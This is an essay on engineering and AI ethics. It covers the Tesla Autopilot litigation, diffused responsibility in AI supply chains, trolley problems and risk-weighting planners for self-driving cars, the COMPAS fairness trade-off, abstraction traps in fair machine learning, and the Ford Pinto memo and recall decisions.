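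In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. The appeal was still pending in July, when the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). Tesla has settled other cases before they reached a jury. In one, reported by Ifeng in September, a judge had allowed the plaintiffs to argue that the name "Autopilot" and Elon Musk's public statements misled drivers about what the system could do.

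The verdict is one jury's view and may be overturned, but its division of fault is more informative than naming a single cause would be. It assigns McGee most of the blame and still gives Tesla a reason to change its design. In another crash, a Tesla hit a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). That finding establishes who controlled the car's speed, but it would take further inquiry to find out why the driver pressed the pedal and whether anything about the car made the mistake more likely.

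### Up and down the supply chain

Software engineers divide large programs into modules, self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. This lets many people work at once and makes some faults easier to repair. Widder and Nafus argue that dividing work this way also encourages developers to treat harm as somebody else's responsibility. They interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. The participants consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought someone outside their own team should deal with it.

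A university researcher had developed a general method for improving models. When the interviewers asked whether any use of it would concern him, he mentioned only "general ways in which you can abuse machine learning." Another engineer built machine translation demonstrations from existing parts. He said his team wasn't taking full responsibility for the underlying framework because it came from an open-source project. He didn't expect anyone to check his demonstrations for bias, and thought final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. A third participant led the technical work at a virtual reality company with defence clients. His product was close to its users, but programme managers dealt with them, so he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects."

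If these three worked on the same product, each could give a sensible reason for leaving the question to someone else, and nobody would examine it. Widder and Nafus didn't think participants were making excuses, but noticed that people often used the passive voice for decisions they could have made differently. The translation engineer said that "the data input was taken from official available sources," as if nobody had chosen the data.

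Developers may not recognise such choices as ethical ones. In *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers*, Griffin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 developers and found that they had some authority to intervene in their systems for ethical reasons, but often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they were making. The translation engineer's choice of data probably felt like an ordinary technical step, in which case he handed over an ethical question without realising he faced one.

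Responsibility also gets lost inside companies. One participant told Widder and Nafus that he didn't think about responsible AI because nobody had given him time to. At another company, engineers often filled in the ethics assessments, although a colleague who talked to customers thought he might do it better. Some teams gave the forms to contractors.

Seeing the people affected can change this. A client asked one developer's team for "object tracking" in a garment factory. She watched the videos, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised the system would report them as idle whenever they took a break. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up. Perhaps nobody else on the team had watched the videos.

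These interviews can't show how common such attitudes are, since the researchers found some participants through their own contacts. The interviews also ended before chatbots became widely used, but companies still build products on models that other companies trained, so the opportunities to pass responsibility along remain.

### When it is right to hand responsibility over

Nobody can check every use of a system. One participant in the same interviews knew all his current clients, but didn't see how he could follow what 10,000 of them did once the software was public. A hospital knows its patients better than a software supplier does. But some users set out to do harm, and some AI researchers consider this the main worry about AI. Engineers who build safety-critical systems divide responsibility deliberately. *What's my role?* (2024) proposes a way to record who is responsible for what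 in safety-critical systems that include AI, so that people settle this during development instead of after an accident.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests dividing responsibility according to each party's "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity." It keeps the main responsibility with the organisation that uses the AI, but warns that this organisation may not know about a risk. Suppliers may have kept the risk confidential or not noticed it, or the risk may arise only when someone combines their components.

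This suggests that engineers can fairly hand responsibility for a hazard to someone who knows about it and has the time, authority and means to prevent the harm. The engineers are still responsible for whatever only they know or can do.

Suppose a company sells translation software to a hospital, and its engineers know that the software sometimes drops "not" when it translates into Somali. Only the hospital knows that its nurses will use the software for instructions about medicines. If the engineers warn the hospital, it can have an interpreter check those instructions, and it is largely responsible if it doesn't. If they write only that "users should verify all translations," they are asking nurses who can't read Somali to do the checking.

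## The trolley problem and the engineers of self-driving cars

The trolley problem is a set of philosophical puzzles about whether someone may cause one death to prevent several. Philosophers have been applying it to self-driving cars for more than a decade, and many of the engineers who build the cars think it has almost nothing to do with their work. Their view could be denial of a life-and-death ethical question or a reasoned rejection of it.

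### From trolleys to cars

Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967. The driver of a runaway trolley can stay on a track where he will kill five people or turn onto one where he will kill one. Most people think he may turn. Foot compared him with a judge who could prevent deadly riots by executing an innocent man, which seems plainly wrong. She explained the difference by arguing that the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will harm someone whatever he does, so he may choose the smaller harm, but the judge would have to harm an innocent man to help others.

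In 1985 Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander who can pull a switch. The bystander harms nobody by doing nothing, so pulling the switch is impermissible on Foot's account, but Thomson thought it was permissible. It seemed wrong to her, however, to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, though this also kills one person to save five. The original trolley problem was to explain this difference, and no explanation is generally accepted. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, notes that Thomson eventually gave up the view that the bystander may turn the trolley.

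In the car version, a group of pedestrians runs into the street, and the car can avoid them only by swerving onto the pavement and killing someone there. A human driver would react by instinct, but a self-driving car runs software that its developers wrote or trained long before, so they seem to have decided who will die.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology turned trolley problems involving self-driving cars into an online survey, the Moral Machine experiment, and published the results in 2018. They collected 40 million responses from 233 countries and territories. Visitors chose whom a car should spare among characters who differed in age, sex, social status and whether they were crossing legally. People strongly preferred to save the larger group and tended to favour the young. Some researchers proposed combining the answers to program real cars.

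But the survey made people choose a side. In a smaller study, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let participants say that the car should treat both sides equally, and the share who favoured people of high status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%. Scholars disagree about whether most participants still wanted to save the larger group. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair report in a book that 81.6% did. In Hölzer's reading of the study's supplementary data, 81.6% preferred equal treatment and only 17.9% preferred to save the larger group. Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, add that people can understand "equal" treatment in different ways, such as the car tossing a coin or just staying in its lane.

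### Four objections

Some engineers object that trolley problems are too rare to matter. For *Bearing the weight*, Milford, Elger and Shaw (2024) interviewed 24 experts in Switzerland, most of whom worked on self-driving cars or related systems. Fifteen raised collisions as an ethical issue. Nine considered them a major challenge, and six thought they would happen too seldom to take seriously. In *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles*, a published discussion (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers explains why trolley problems are rare. He says that a car's sensors leave it uncertain about what is happening, and that very few of the possibilities offer exactly two outcomes that are both fatal, because most include a less harmful option.

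Philosophers reply that cars travel billions of miles a year, so even very rare events will occur. In one example from the literature, a bus swerves into a car's lane on a two-lane bridge, and the car can either brake and hit the bus or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. I find this reply only partly persuasive.

 Rarity is a good reason to spend less effort on a problem, but it can't show that the problem raises no ethical question.

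A second objection is that cars can't tell people apart in the way the Moral Machine assumes. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz and wrote his article as a doctoral candidate, says that current systems can't reliably detect age, sex or social status, and sometimes can't even count the people in front of them. Philip Koopman, an engineer specialising in self-driving car safety, asked what would happen if cars gave priority to hospital staff but recognised only those wearing scrubs. He suggested that other pedestrians would start wearing "safety scrubs" to improve their odds.

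William Widen, a law professor in the same discussion, was less sure that the technology was far off. He had seen a system at Georgia Tech that could give each person in a scene a different weight, and thought phones might supply the personal details. Koopman replied that a fairly accurate demonstration might be close, but a version that worked in real time on every road was not.

This objection defeats the Moral Machine's version of the problem, at least for now, but a car can still unfairly put some people at greater risk without anyone intending it. Koopman's team found that a widely used vision system sometimes failed to detect people in high-visibility clothing, and Hölzer points out that children are harder to detect because they are small. A car can also distinguish a cyclist from a lorry, which is enough to raise the question of how much risk each should bear.

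Engineers also argue that a car facing a choice between two deaths has already made a mistake. Kuipers compares it to a learner driver, who is taught to slow down on a narrow street in case something appears. Good drivers recognise what he calls "upstream decision points," where they can still avoid the dilemma. This argument directs attention to where engineers can probably save the most lives, but it doesn't cover a boulder that falls onto the road without warning. Engineers must also still make an ethical choice about how much the car should slow down. Slowing down protects a child who might run out from behind a parked car, but it makes the passengers' trip longer. Hardly anyone would ride in a car that crept past every parked vehicle, even though it would be very safe.

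Hölzer argues that the car should brake by default. Swerving may take it onto a poor surface, roll it over or send it towards someone its sensors have missed. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, lets a car swerve only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users, does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. These conditions rule out driving into one pedestrian to save five.

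That clearly answers the standard trolley case, but somebody still has to decide how the software weighs the occupants' safety against everyone else's, and how likely a danger must be before the car brakes. Uber's engineers made the latter kind of decision when they delayed hard braking by one second to allow for false alarms.

### Training for the whole road

Philosophers have a general defence against the complaint that trolley cases are unrealistic. They leave out details on purpose, to isolate one moral question, and can put them back. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, suggest a switch with only an 80% chance of diverting the trolley, or a bystander who may be legally liable for the result.

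Basl and Behrends are philosophers, but they agree with the engineers that trolley cases shouldn't dictate what a car does in a crash. Their reason is that self-driving cars depend on machine learning. Developers choose the examples the system learns from, and a choice that improves its behaviour in one situation may worsen it in another.

They imagine two programmers arguing about what to include in a self-driving car's training data. One wants to devote half the data to unavoidable accidents because handling them correctly is so important. The other wants to leave these out and train the car for ordinary driving, because that will keep it out of accidents.

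Suppose a fleet meets two trolley-like cases a year, and special training would save four lives in each. If the training also made the cars slightly worse at ordinary junctions and caused 20 more deaths a year there, anyone who wanted to save the most lives would leave it out. The fleet might then hit five people instead of one in a rare case, but its designers would still have followed the principle many people draw from the trolley problem, which is to save as many lives as possible.

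Basl and Behrends's argument shows that a judgment about what a car should do in one crash doesn't directly determine how to design the car. Their conclusion about training depends on a trade-off they imagine but don't measure. If developers could prepare a car for dilemmas without making it worse at anything else, they should do so under the same principle.

### What companies publish and what experts say

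*Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (Martinho, Herber and colleagues, 2021) compared 238 academic articles on the ethics of self-driving cars with 86 business and technical reports from the industry. The reports came from 29 of the 66 companies that held permits to test such cars in California in June 2020. More than half of the articles mentioned the trolley problem, but none of the company reports described a case like it.

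Nuro, which makes delivery vehicles that carry no people, came closest to addressing the trolley problem. It wrote in a report that in an unavoidable collision, its vehicle could put the safety of humans ahead of its contents. This is an easy choice because the vehicle has no passengers to protect. Other companies acknowledged that some crashes would still happen, and wrote about testing rare situations in simulation. They also described slowing down when something blocked the car's view, much as Kuipers recommends.

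These reports are weak evidence of what engineers think. Companies wrote them for investors, customers and regulators, and had good commercial reasons not to discuss whom their cars might kill. Their silence could reflect denial, a reasoned rejection of the trolley problem or legal advice. None of the reports addressed fairness either, although how to distribute risk among road users is largely a question of fairness.

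Interviews reveal more about the reasons. In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) put two cases to 46 experts, 33 of whom had helped develop self-driving cars. In the first, a car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the second, a boulder falls in front of the car, which must either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. After each answer, the interviewers changed details, such as by adding people or making one of them a child, to see whether the expert would reconsider.

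Thirteen experts kept their original opinion in both cases, and eight changed it in both. Six changed it only in the first case and two only in the second. Another eleven wavered without adopting a new view, and the researchers classed the remaining six as evasive.

Seventeen experts appealed to the number of lives at stake, some for practical reasons. One argued that a single person's movements are easier to predict than a group's, so giving the group more room is safer. Ten stressed the rules of the road, and several changed their minds about the first case on hearing that one pedestrian was on the wrong side. Ten mentioned responsibility. Eight wouldn't sacrifice the pedestrian in the second case whatever the interviewers changed, because the occupant had accepted the risk of travelling by car and the pedestrian hadn't. Five considered whether the people were good or valuable to society,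 and three insisted on protecting the occupant.

The interviewers tailored their challenges to each person, so these counts can't establish which reason matters most to experts. The sample was also mainly Western, and the researchers recruited some participants through other participants. Still, most of the experts were willing to discuss the cases, which is evidence against the idea that engineers refuse to see an ethical question here.

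Even some of the "evasive" answers were objections to the question. One expert said that "the car does not only have these two options" and wanted it to decide by distributing risk according to several principles, which is closer to reasoned rejection than evasion. One participant in the Swiss interviews came nearer to denial, asking, "where's the ethical issue with an iPhone?", but almost immediately raised the possibility of a monopoly on mobility.

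### Sharing risk in ordinary traffic

The expert who wanted the car to distribute risk was describing a problem engineers already work on. A car's planning software continually chooses a path and a speed, and each choice exposes some people to more risk than others. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts about everyday decisions, such as overtaking cyclists, and identified 13 categories of reasons that should inform those decisions (*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*).

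Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that makes such choices explicit. It generates many paths, estimates the risk each poses to every road user, and discards those above a maximum acceptable risk if it has a better option. It then picks the path with the best combined score for risk, travel time and comfort, and repeats the process a moment later.

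Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner estimates harm from American crash data, using the two parties' speeds and masses, the angle of the collision, and whether a vehicle's body protects them. It does not use age or sex. Mass matters because the lighter party's speed changes more. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by about 94% of the speed difference between them, and the car's by about 6%.

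The risk part of the cost combines four principles:

Risk cost = *w*₁ × average risk + *w*₂ × inequality of risk + *w*₃ × worst possible harm − *w*₁ × responsibility discount

The average favours the path with the least total risk. The inequality term penalises differences in risk between people. The third term depends on the most severe possible harm, however unlikely, and so protects whoever would be worst off. The discount gives somewhat less weight to the risk to people who create the danger, such as a pedestrian who deliberately runs in front of the car, but never reduces that weight to zero. The *w*s are weights that someone has to choose.

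In an example with invented figures, a car passes between a cyclist and a lorry. Hitting the cyclist would cause the cyclist a harm of 0.5, and hitting the lorry would cause the car's passenger a harm of 0.2. To keep the sums short, the example ignores the small risk to the lorry driver and the small risk to the passenger from hitting the cyclist. The risks are per 100,000 passes.

| Car's position | Collisions with cyclist | Cyclist's risk | Collisions with lorry | Passenger's risk | Average risk | Difference |
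|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the cyclist | 40 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 10.5 | 19 |
| In the middle | 12 | 6 | 15 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Near the lorry | 4 | 2 | 30 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

A planner that minimises only its passenger's risk drives near the cyclist. One that minimises average risk drives near the lorry, and one that minimises inequality stays in the middle. If average risk and inequality have equal weight, the middle has the lower total, 7.5 against 8. If average risk counts three times as much as inequality, the car moves towards the lorry, where the total is 16 against 16.5. The worst possible harm is 0.5 in every position, so the principle of minimising it makes no difference unless the car slows down. The car could also wait behind the cyclist, which would nearly eliminate both risks but take longer.

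None of these options involves choosing a victim, and on almost every trip nobody will be hurt. But over millions of trips, the weights affect how many cyclists and how many passengers are injured. Developers have considered this kind of positioning for years. Milford and colleagues mention a 2014 Google patent for a car that could position itself within its lane to lower its own risk.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner against a selfish one in 2,000 simulated scenarios. The highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists were significantly lower with the ethical planner, while the highest risks to the car were similar. The crash results were less conclusive, because there were few crashes and the two planners did about the same total harm to other road users. The simulated road users didn't react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility discount.

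*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) cites a published comment objecting that the planner's principles can conflict in some situations, as the average and the inequality do in the table. Tolksdorf and colleagues add that the planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A self-driving car might pass through a slower vehicle's blind spot and then safely pull in front of it, but the other driver may not have known the car was there.

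Researchers built a planner that also estimates how well other road users can predict the car's movements, and ran it in 683 simulated scenarios. When the planner balanced everyone's perspective instead of considering only the car's, the car's risk score rose by 7.5% to 8.7%, while the score for each other road user fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. Considering only the others' perspective gave the worst overall result because it put too much risk on the car. The researchers had to set by hand how uncertain the other drivers were, so the percentages may not carry over to real traffic.

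### Who sets the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their tests, but think society should agree on the final values and the maximum acceptable risk. In the Swiss interviews, 17 of the 24 experts wanted an ethical framework, and 12 accepted some moral responsibility for how the cars behave. One programmer would refuse to program a car for a dilemma without clear guidance.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires an accident-avoidance system that puts human life first and doesn't weigh lives by personal characteristics. That rules out many of the choices the Moral Machine presented, even if sensors improve. The law and UN Regulation 157 both aim to minimise harm, but neither sets weights for dividing small risks between a passenger and a cyclist.

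The international standard on the subject, ISO 39003, also leaves this open. ISO's *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023) describes it as "protocol guidelines" that companies could choose to certify themselves against. It covers only cars that can drive themselves everywhere, which excludes robotaxis confined to particular cities. It lists ethical considerations for designers but sets no requirements for the outcomes, so a company could follow it and still choose any of the three positions in the table.

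Engineers therefore have good grounds for rejecting the trolley problem as a specification for cars. Their objections to sorting people by age or status are strong, and braking is a sensible default. But an engineer who concludes that the planner raises no ethical question is in denial, because someone still has to choose how much delay a pedestrian's safety is worth and how closely the car may pass a cyclist to keep its passenger away from a lorry. Traffic law may set a minimum passing distance, but the company decides how much more space to leave, and the cyclist has no way of knowing what it chose.

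## Turning an ethical question into a technical one

When engineers write software that divides risk between a cyclist and a passenger, they turn a moral question into a set of weights. They treat many other ethical questions the same way, usually by choosing a harm, defining a measure of it, setting a target and then optimising.

Suppose parents complain that a video app is ruining their children's evenings. The company picks lost sleep as the harm to work on, which leaves out what the children watch and the arguments over putting the phone down. The company can't observe sleep, so the team measures how long accounts registered to under-16s use the app after midnight. That misses every child who gave a false age. A manager sets a target of 30% less by the end of March, because 30% sounds ambitious and won't cost much revenue. The engineers choose the cheapest way to reach it, which is to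 log these accounts out at midnight. The measured use falls by 34%, because some of the children go to sleep and others sign up again as adults, so their viewing is no longer counted.

The parents still got more than they would have from a sympathetic letter. Before the complaint was turned into a metric, nobody was responsible for children's sleep. Now four engineers work on it, and they can test two designs on different groups of children and keep the better one. If late viewing rises again next year, somebody will probably notice. Alignment researchers have restated worries about AI as machine learning problems partly for these reasons.

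The target is the easiest choice to correct later, because anyone can look at the chart and say that 30% is too low. Which harm to address and how to measure it are harder to revisit, because a team may decide both in one early meeting, and people who join afterwards see only the chart.

### Two measures of fairness

Some American courts use software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. One such tool, COMPAS, scores each defendant from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica studied its scores in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among people who didn't reoffend, the tool had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups, because similar shares of the black and white defendants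 who received one went on to reoffend.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides had their numbers right and that the conflict was unavoidable. The proof rests on one equation:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high-risk. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk.

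The equation follows from counting people. The tool correctly flags a fraction 1 − FNR of the reoffenders. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the number of non-reoffenders gives the false positive rate. In the example below, the tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.25 for both groups, and only the base rates differ.

| | Group A | Group B |
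|---|---|---|
| People | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Reoffenders | 2,000 | 800 |
| Non-reoffenders | 2,000 | 3,200 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 1,500 | 600 |
| Everyone rated high-risk | 1,875 | 750 |
| False alarms | 375 | 150 |
| False positive rate | 18.75% | about 4.7% |

In both groups, 80% of people rated high-risk reoffend, so the rating means the same thing in each. But a non-reoffender in group A is four times as likely to be rated high-risk as one in group B.

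The developers could equalise the false positive rates, but only by giving up something else. If they let group B's rate rise to 18.75%, the tool would wrongly flag 600 of its members, and only half of the high-risk ratings in that group would be correct. They could instead have the tool flag fewer members of group A, until that group's false positive rate fell to group B's. If 80% of the flags in group A were still correct, the tool would then miss 1,625 of the group's 2,000 reoffenders.

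The conflict disappears only if the groups have the same base rate or the tool never raises a false alarm. In the Broward County data, the base rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so COMPAS couldn't meet both ProPublica's and Northpointe's fairness criteria. These measured base rates depend partly on whom the police arrest.

The mathematics can't settle which measure to give up. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one," and shows that the harm depends on what a court does with the rating. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, the average non-reoffender in group A serves about 1.7 months longer than the average non-reoffender in group B, which is 12 months multiplied by the difference between the groups' false positive rates. If the rating leads to a place in job training instead, false positives do little harm,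 and the developers should probably worry more about the people the tool misses.

The measuring was still worth doing. ProPublica couldn't have made its case without it, and the equation shows that the two sides disagreed about who should bear the errors, a disagreement that better statistics wouldn't have resolved.

### What a model leaves out

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, object to treating fairness as a property of a model. They work on fair machine learning themselves, and they criticize a habit they share with other computer scientists. Programmers learn abstraction, which means describing a component only by its inputs and outputs. A bail tool is one component of a court, and Selbst and colleagues argue that only the court can be fair or unfair. They describe five traps that researchers can fall into when they forget this.

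The framing trap is modelling too little of the system. A developer might guarantee that a bail tool keeps racial differences in treatment below a certain percentage. But judges decide whom to release, and they follow the tool's recommendations inconsistently. If a judge overrules the tool more often for one group than another, the guarantee may not hold for the judge's decisions.

Programmers also prize code that other people can reuse, which leads to the portability trap. The same method can sort borrowers, job applicants and defendants, but a definition of fairness that suits one use may be wrong for another. Rejecting a good job applicant ends her chances of getting the job, while letting a weak one through only means the employer holds an unnecessary interview. In a bail hearing, wrongly rating a defendant as high-risk can keep that person in jail. Concerns about fairness may differ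 even between two courts.

Researchers fall into the formalism trap when they treat a mathematical definition as the whole meaning of a word. For example, American employment regulators have a guideline for comparing the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups, and they look for a ratio of at least 80%. Researchers turned this into a formula for discrimination, but in law the ratio is only the start of an inquiry into whether the employer's test relates to the job and whether the employer refused an equally effective but less discriminatory alternative. Legislatures and courts also change what counts as discrimination, but a definition in code stays the same until somebody rewrites it.

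The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a tool changes the behaviour of the people around it. A judge who used to ask about a defendant's job and family might spend the hearing on the score instead. UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* asks developers what unintended changes in behaviour their software might cause. It describes the solutionism trap as failing to see that "the best solution to a problem may not involve technology." If defendants miss hearings because they can't get to court, paying their bus fares might do more good than predicting who will be absent.

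More technical work can address some of these problems. For example, a team can study how local judges use the scores and include that in its model. Calculation can't resolve the formalism trap, because people have to decide what they mean by fairness. Selbst and colleagues want designers to treat judges, employers and institutions as parts of the system. They accept that the result won't transfer easily to another court, so their approach is expensive. A county that can't afford it may go back to relying on judges' unaided opinions, which also have false positive rates, even if nobody has calculated them.

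### The Ford memo

Ford's small car, the Pinto, went on sale in 1970 and became the standard example of a company putting a price on lives. The popular story comes from Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977). Before production, Ford crashed 11 Pintos from behind, and the fuel tanks ruptured in eight of them. The other three had modifications, including a one-dollar piece of plastic. Ford left all of these modifications out of the car it sold. One engineer told the magazine that "safety isn't the issue, trunk space is," because a safer type of tank would leave room for only one set of golf clubs.

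According to the magazine, Ford delayed improvements for eight years because an internal cost-benefit analysis showed that they weren't profitable. The magazine published the figures in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977). Ford's analysts valued 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burn injuries at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each, for a total of about $49.5 million. An $11 repair to 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks would cost $137.5 million, listed in the memo as $137 million. In the popular story, Ford left the Pinto's tank unchanged because the repair would cost more than the deaths, injuries and burned vehicles.

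The legal scholar Gary Schwartz disputed this in a 1991 article, "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case." According to the trade publication WardsAuto, he found that the memo covered American vehicles in general and dealt with fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end crashes. He also found that the analysis didn't cover lawsuits, and that Ford wrote it for federal regulators and put a value on life because the regulators did.

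Readers could have noticed some of this in 1977. The table in Mother Jones has "Static Rollover Test" in its title, and the article says Ford sent the memo to the Department of Transportation. The calculation covers 12.5 million vehicles, but only about two million Pintos were on the road. The $200,000 figure was rounded from a 1972 government report, published two years after the Pinto went on sale. The memo therefore can't have determined the car's original design, though Mother Jones maintained that the same $11 change would also have helped in rear-end crashes.

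Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, used original documents and interviews to argue that nobody at Ford decided to sell an unsafe car. They see the Pinto as the product of routine work in separate parts of the organisation. This does not excuse Ford, because its engineers had seen the tanks rupture and the company used a memo to oppose a rule that, by its own figures, would have prevented 180 deaths.

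Ford and its critics could each choose an accurate number that supported their side, because how dangerous the Pinto was depends on the measure. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) sets out several measures that Schwartz considered. The Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year per million cars, compared with 7.3 for small cars in general. Its overall death rate was 8.7% below the average for its class in 1975 and 4.7% below in 1976. But the critics were complaining about fires after rear-end crashes, and the Pinto's death rate from those was about a fifth higher than that of comparable cars. Schwartz warned that this last comparison was unreliable, partly because it included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no fuel tank at the back.

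### Deciding on recalls

Dennis Gioia joined Ford in 1972 as a critic of big business who hoped to change it from the inside. A year later he was coordinating the company's recalls. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (reprinted in 2013), he explains why he voted twice against recommending a recall of the Pinto.

Gioia had about 100 active recalls to oversee, and he treated something as a new problem only if it had many reports or a directly traceable cause. Reports of Pintos "lighting up" in rear-end accidents met neither condition. One came with photographs of a burned-out car in which several people had died, and he filed it with the rest. Later, a burned Pinto at a Ford depot revolted him so much that he put the case up for review. His colleagues wondered why he had raised it, and everyone, including Gioia, voted against a recall.

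The office reconsidered when it learned of the crash tests. This time it compared the Pinto with other small cars and found it "merely the worst of a bad lot," and not by a wide margin. Gioia again voted with the others against recommending a recall. The office had begun with reports that people were burning to death in a car, then asked whether there were enough reports, and later whether the car was much worse than its competitors.

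Gioia needed a way to sort cases, since Ford couldn't recall every car that might have a fault. He thinks he had learned a "script," a routine for recognising and responding to a type of case, that had no ethical component. He remembers "no strong ethical overtones" to the decision. He evidently didn't believe he was hiding a deadly defect, because he drove a Pinto himself and sold it to his sister. He defended his votes for years, but came to think he should have done everything he could to get the cars off the road.

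Gioia is explaining his own conduct long after the event, and he admits that his analysis might look self-serving. He also repeats the popular version of the memo, citing the Mother Jones writer. He is a much better witness to how his own office worked than to the memo, and he doesn't describe anyone there comparing the price of a repair with the value of a life.

### If nobody measures

The economist W. Kip Viscusi thinks that one response to the Ford memo, that companies should never put a price on lives, makes people less safe. For *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), he presented legal cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. They imposed punitive damages more often when the company had systematically weighed risks against costs. A company's lawyers might reasonably conclude that skipping the analysis was legally safer.

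In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, Viscusi argues that General Motors failed to think systematically about safety because courts are hostile to cost-benefit analyses. The ignition switch case partly supports him. To make a table like Ford's, GM's engineers would have had to estimate how many people a stalled car might kill, instead of treating the fault as an inconvenience. But fear of juries is a poor explanation for why they didn't know that the airbags would fail.

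Viscusi wants companies to have legal protection for their risk analyses and to value lives much more highly. He recommends the figure used in American transport policy, which was $9.1 million when he wrote. Ford's repair would have broken even at about $690,000 per death, so Ford's conclusion followed from the lower value it had borrowed from the regulators. At $9.1 million, the 180 deaths alone come to more than $1.6 billion, which would justify the repair even at five times its original cost, a rough allowance for inflation since the 1970s.

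Measuring has also made car fires rarer. American regulations require manufacturers to crash-test cars for fuel leaks, and a 2003 rule made the rear-impact test more severe. NHTSA later found that the change had reduced post-crash fires by 50% to 60%. It is harder to establish how many lives such rules save because, as *Polishing up the Pinto* points out, the national crash records don't distinguish people killed by fire from those killed by something else in the same crash.

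### Benchmarks and social claims

Machine learning researchers often replace a social question with a technical one before anyone has raised a concern. They might promise safer medical care in a paper and then offer only a benchmark score as evidence. Kou and colleagues call the difference between such promises and what the methods deliver the "claim-reality gap." One of their examples is a 2014 paper that described face recognition as "closely approaching human-level performance." Police later arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, because of a face recognition error.

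Kou and colleagues don't show that the paper contributed to the arrest, and they leave tracing such links to future research. Their complaint about evidence doesn't depend on that link, since a high score on a set of photographs can't establish that police should rely on a match. They suggest that experienced readers don't take these promises seriously, but other researchers can still cite them to gain authority and funding. They make an exception for a long-running conference on applied AI, where papers usually support their claims with more than benchmark scores.

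Students may learn early to turn ethical questions into technical ones. Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026), in *Abstracted Away*, recall a data science assignment in which they used medical records to predict insurance risk. The instructions told them to delete the records of people whose data were too far from the norm, because keeping them would make the model worse. A discussion question asked them to reflect on the people whose records they were deleting, who might suffer if the model worked badly for them. The assignment then continued with the records deleted, and an automatic grader left the students no way to object. In the final project, their credit depended on their place on a leaderboard.

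Raman and colleagues object only to abstraction they call "ungrounded", which removes details that matter for its purpose or exposes people to harm. Deleting unusual patients from the data fits that description if an insurer will later use the model on them. The account comes from three researchers' memories, which they discussed in 16 hours of recorded conversations, so it can't show how common such assignments are.

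They also recommend that researchers treat their distress as a sign of real harm instead of learning to suppress it. Gioia's experience suggests that this can help but isn't enough. His revulsion at the burned car got the Pinto onto the agenda, but it didn't change the vote because the office's criteria didn't take such reactions into account.

### When a reframing keeps the question

One way to test a technical reframing is to imagine that the team has met its target and ask the people who raised the concern what they would still want to know. The parents who complained about the video app would ask whether their children were sleeping. The team's measure doesn't show this, but the company could improve it by surveying families. The parents might also ask how much revenue the company would give up to protect children's sleep, which is a choice that no measure can settle. The reframing keeps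 the original question if the team fixes the measure and someone with the authority to make that choice makes it openly, so that the people affected can dispute it.

A defendant whom COMPAS wrongly rated high-risk could ask why people who do not reoffend should receive that rating more often in one group than in another. Northpointe can explain which measure it prefers, but a court or legislature should choose the measure and give its reasons.

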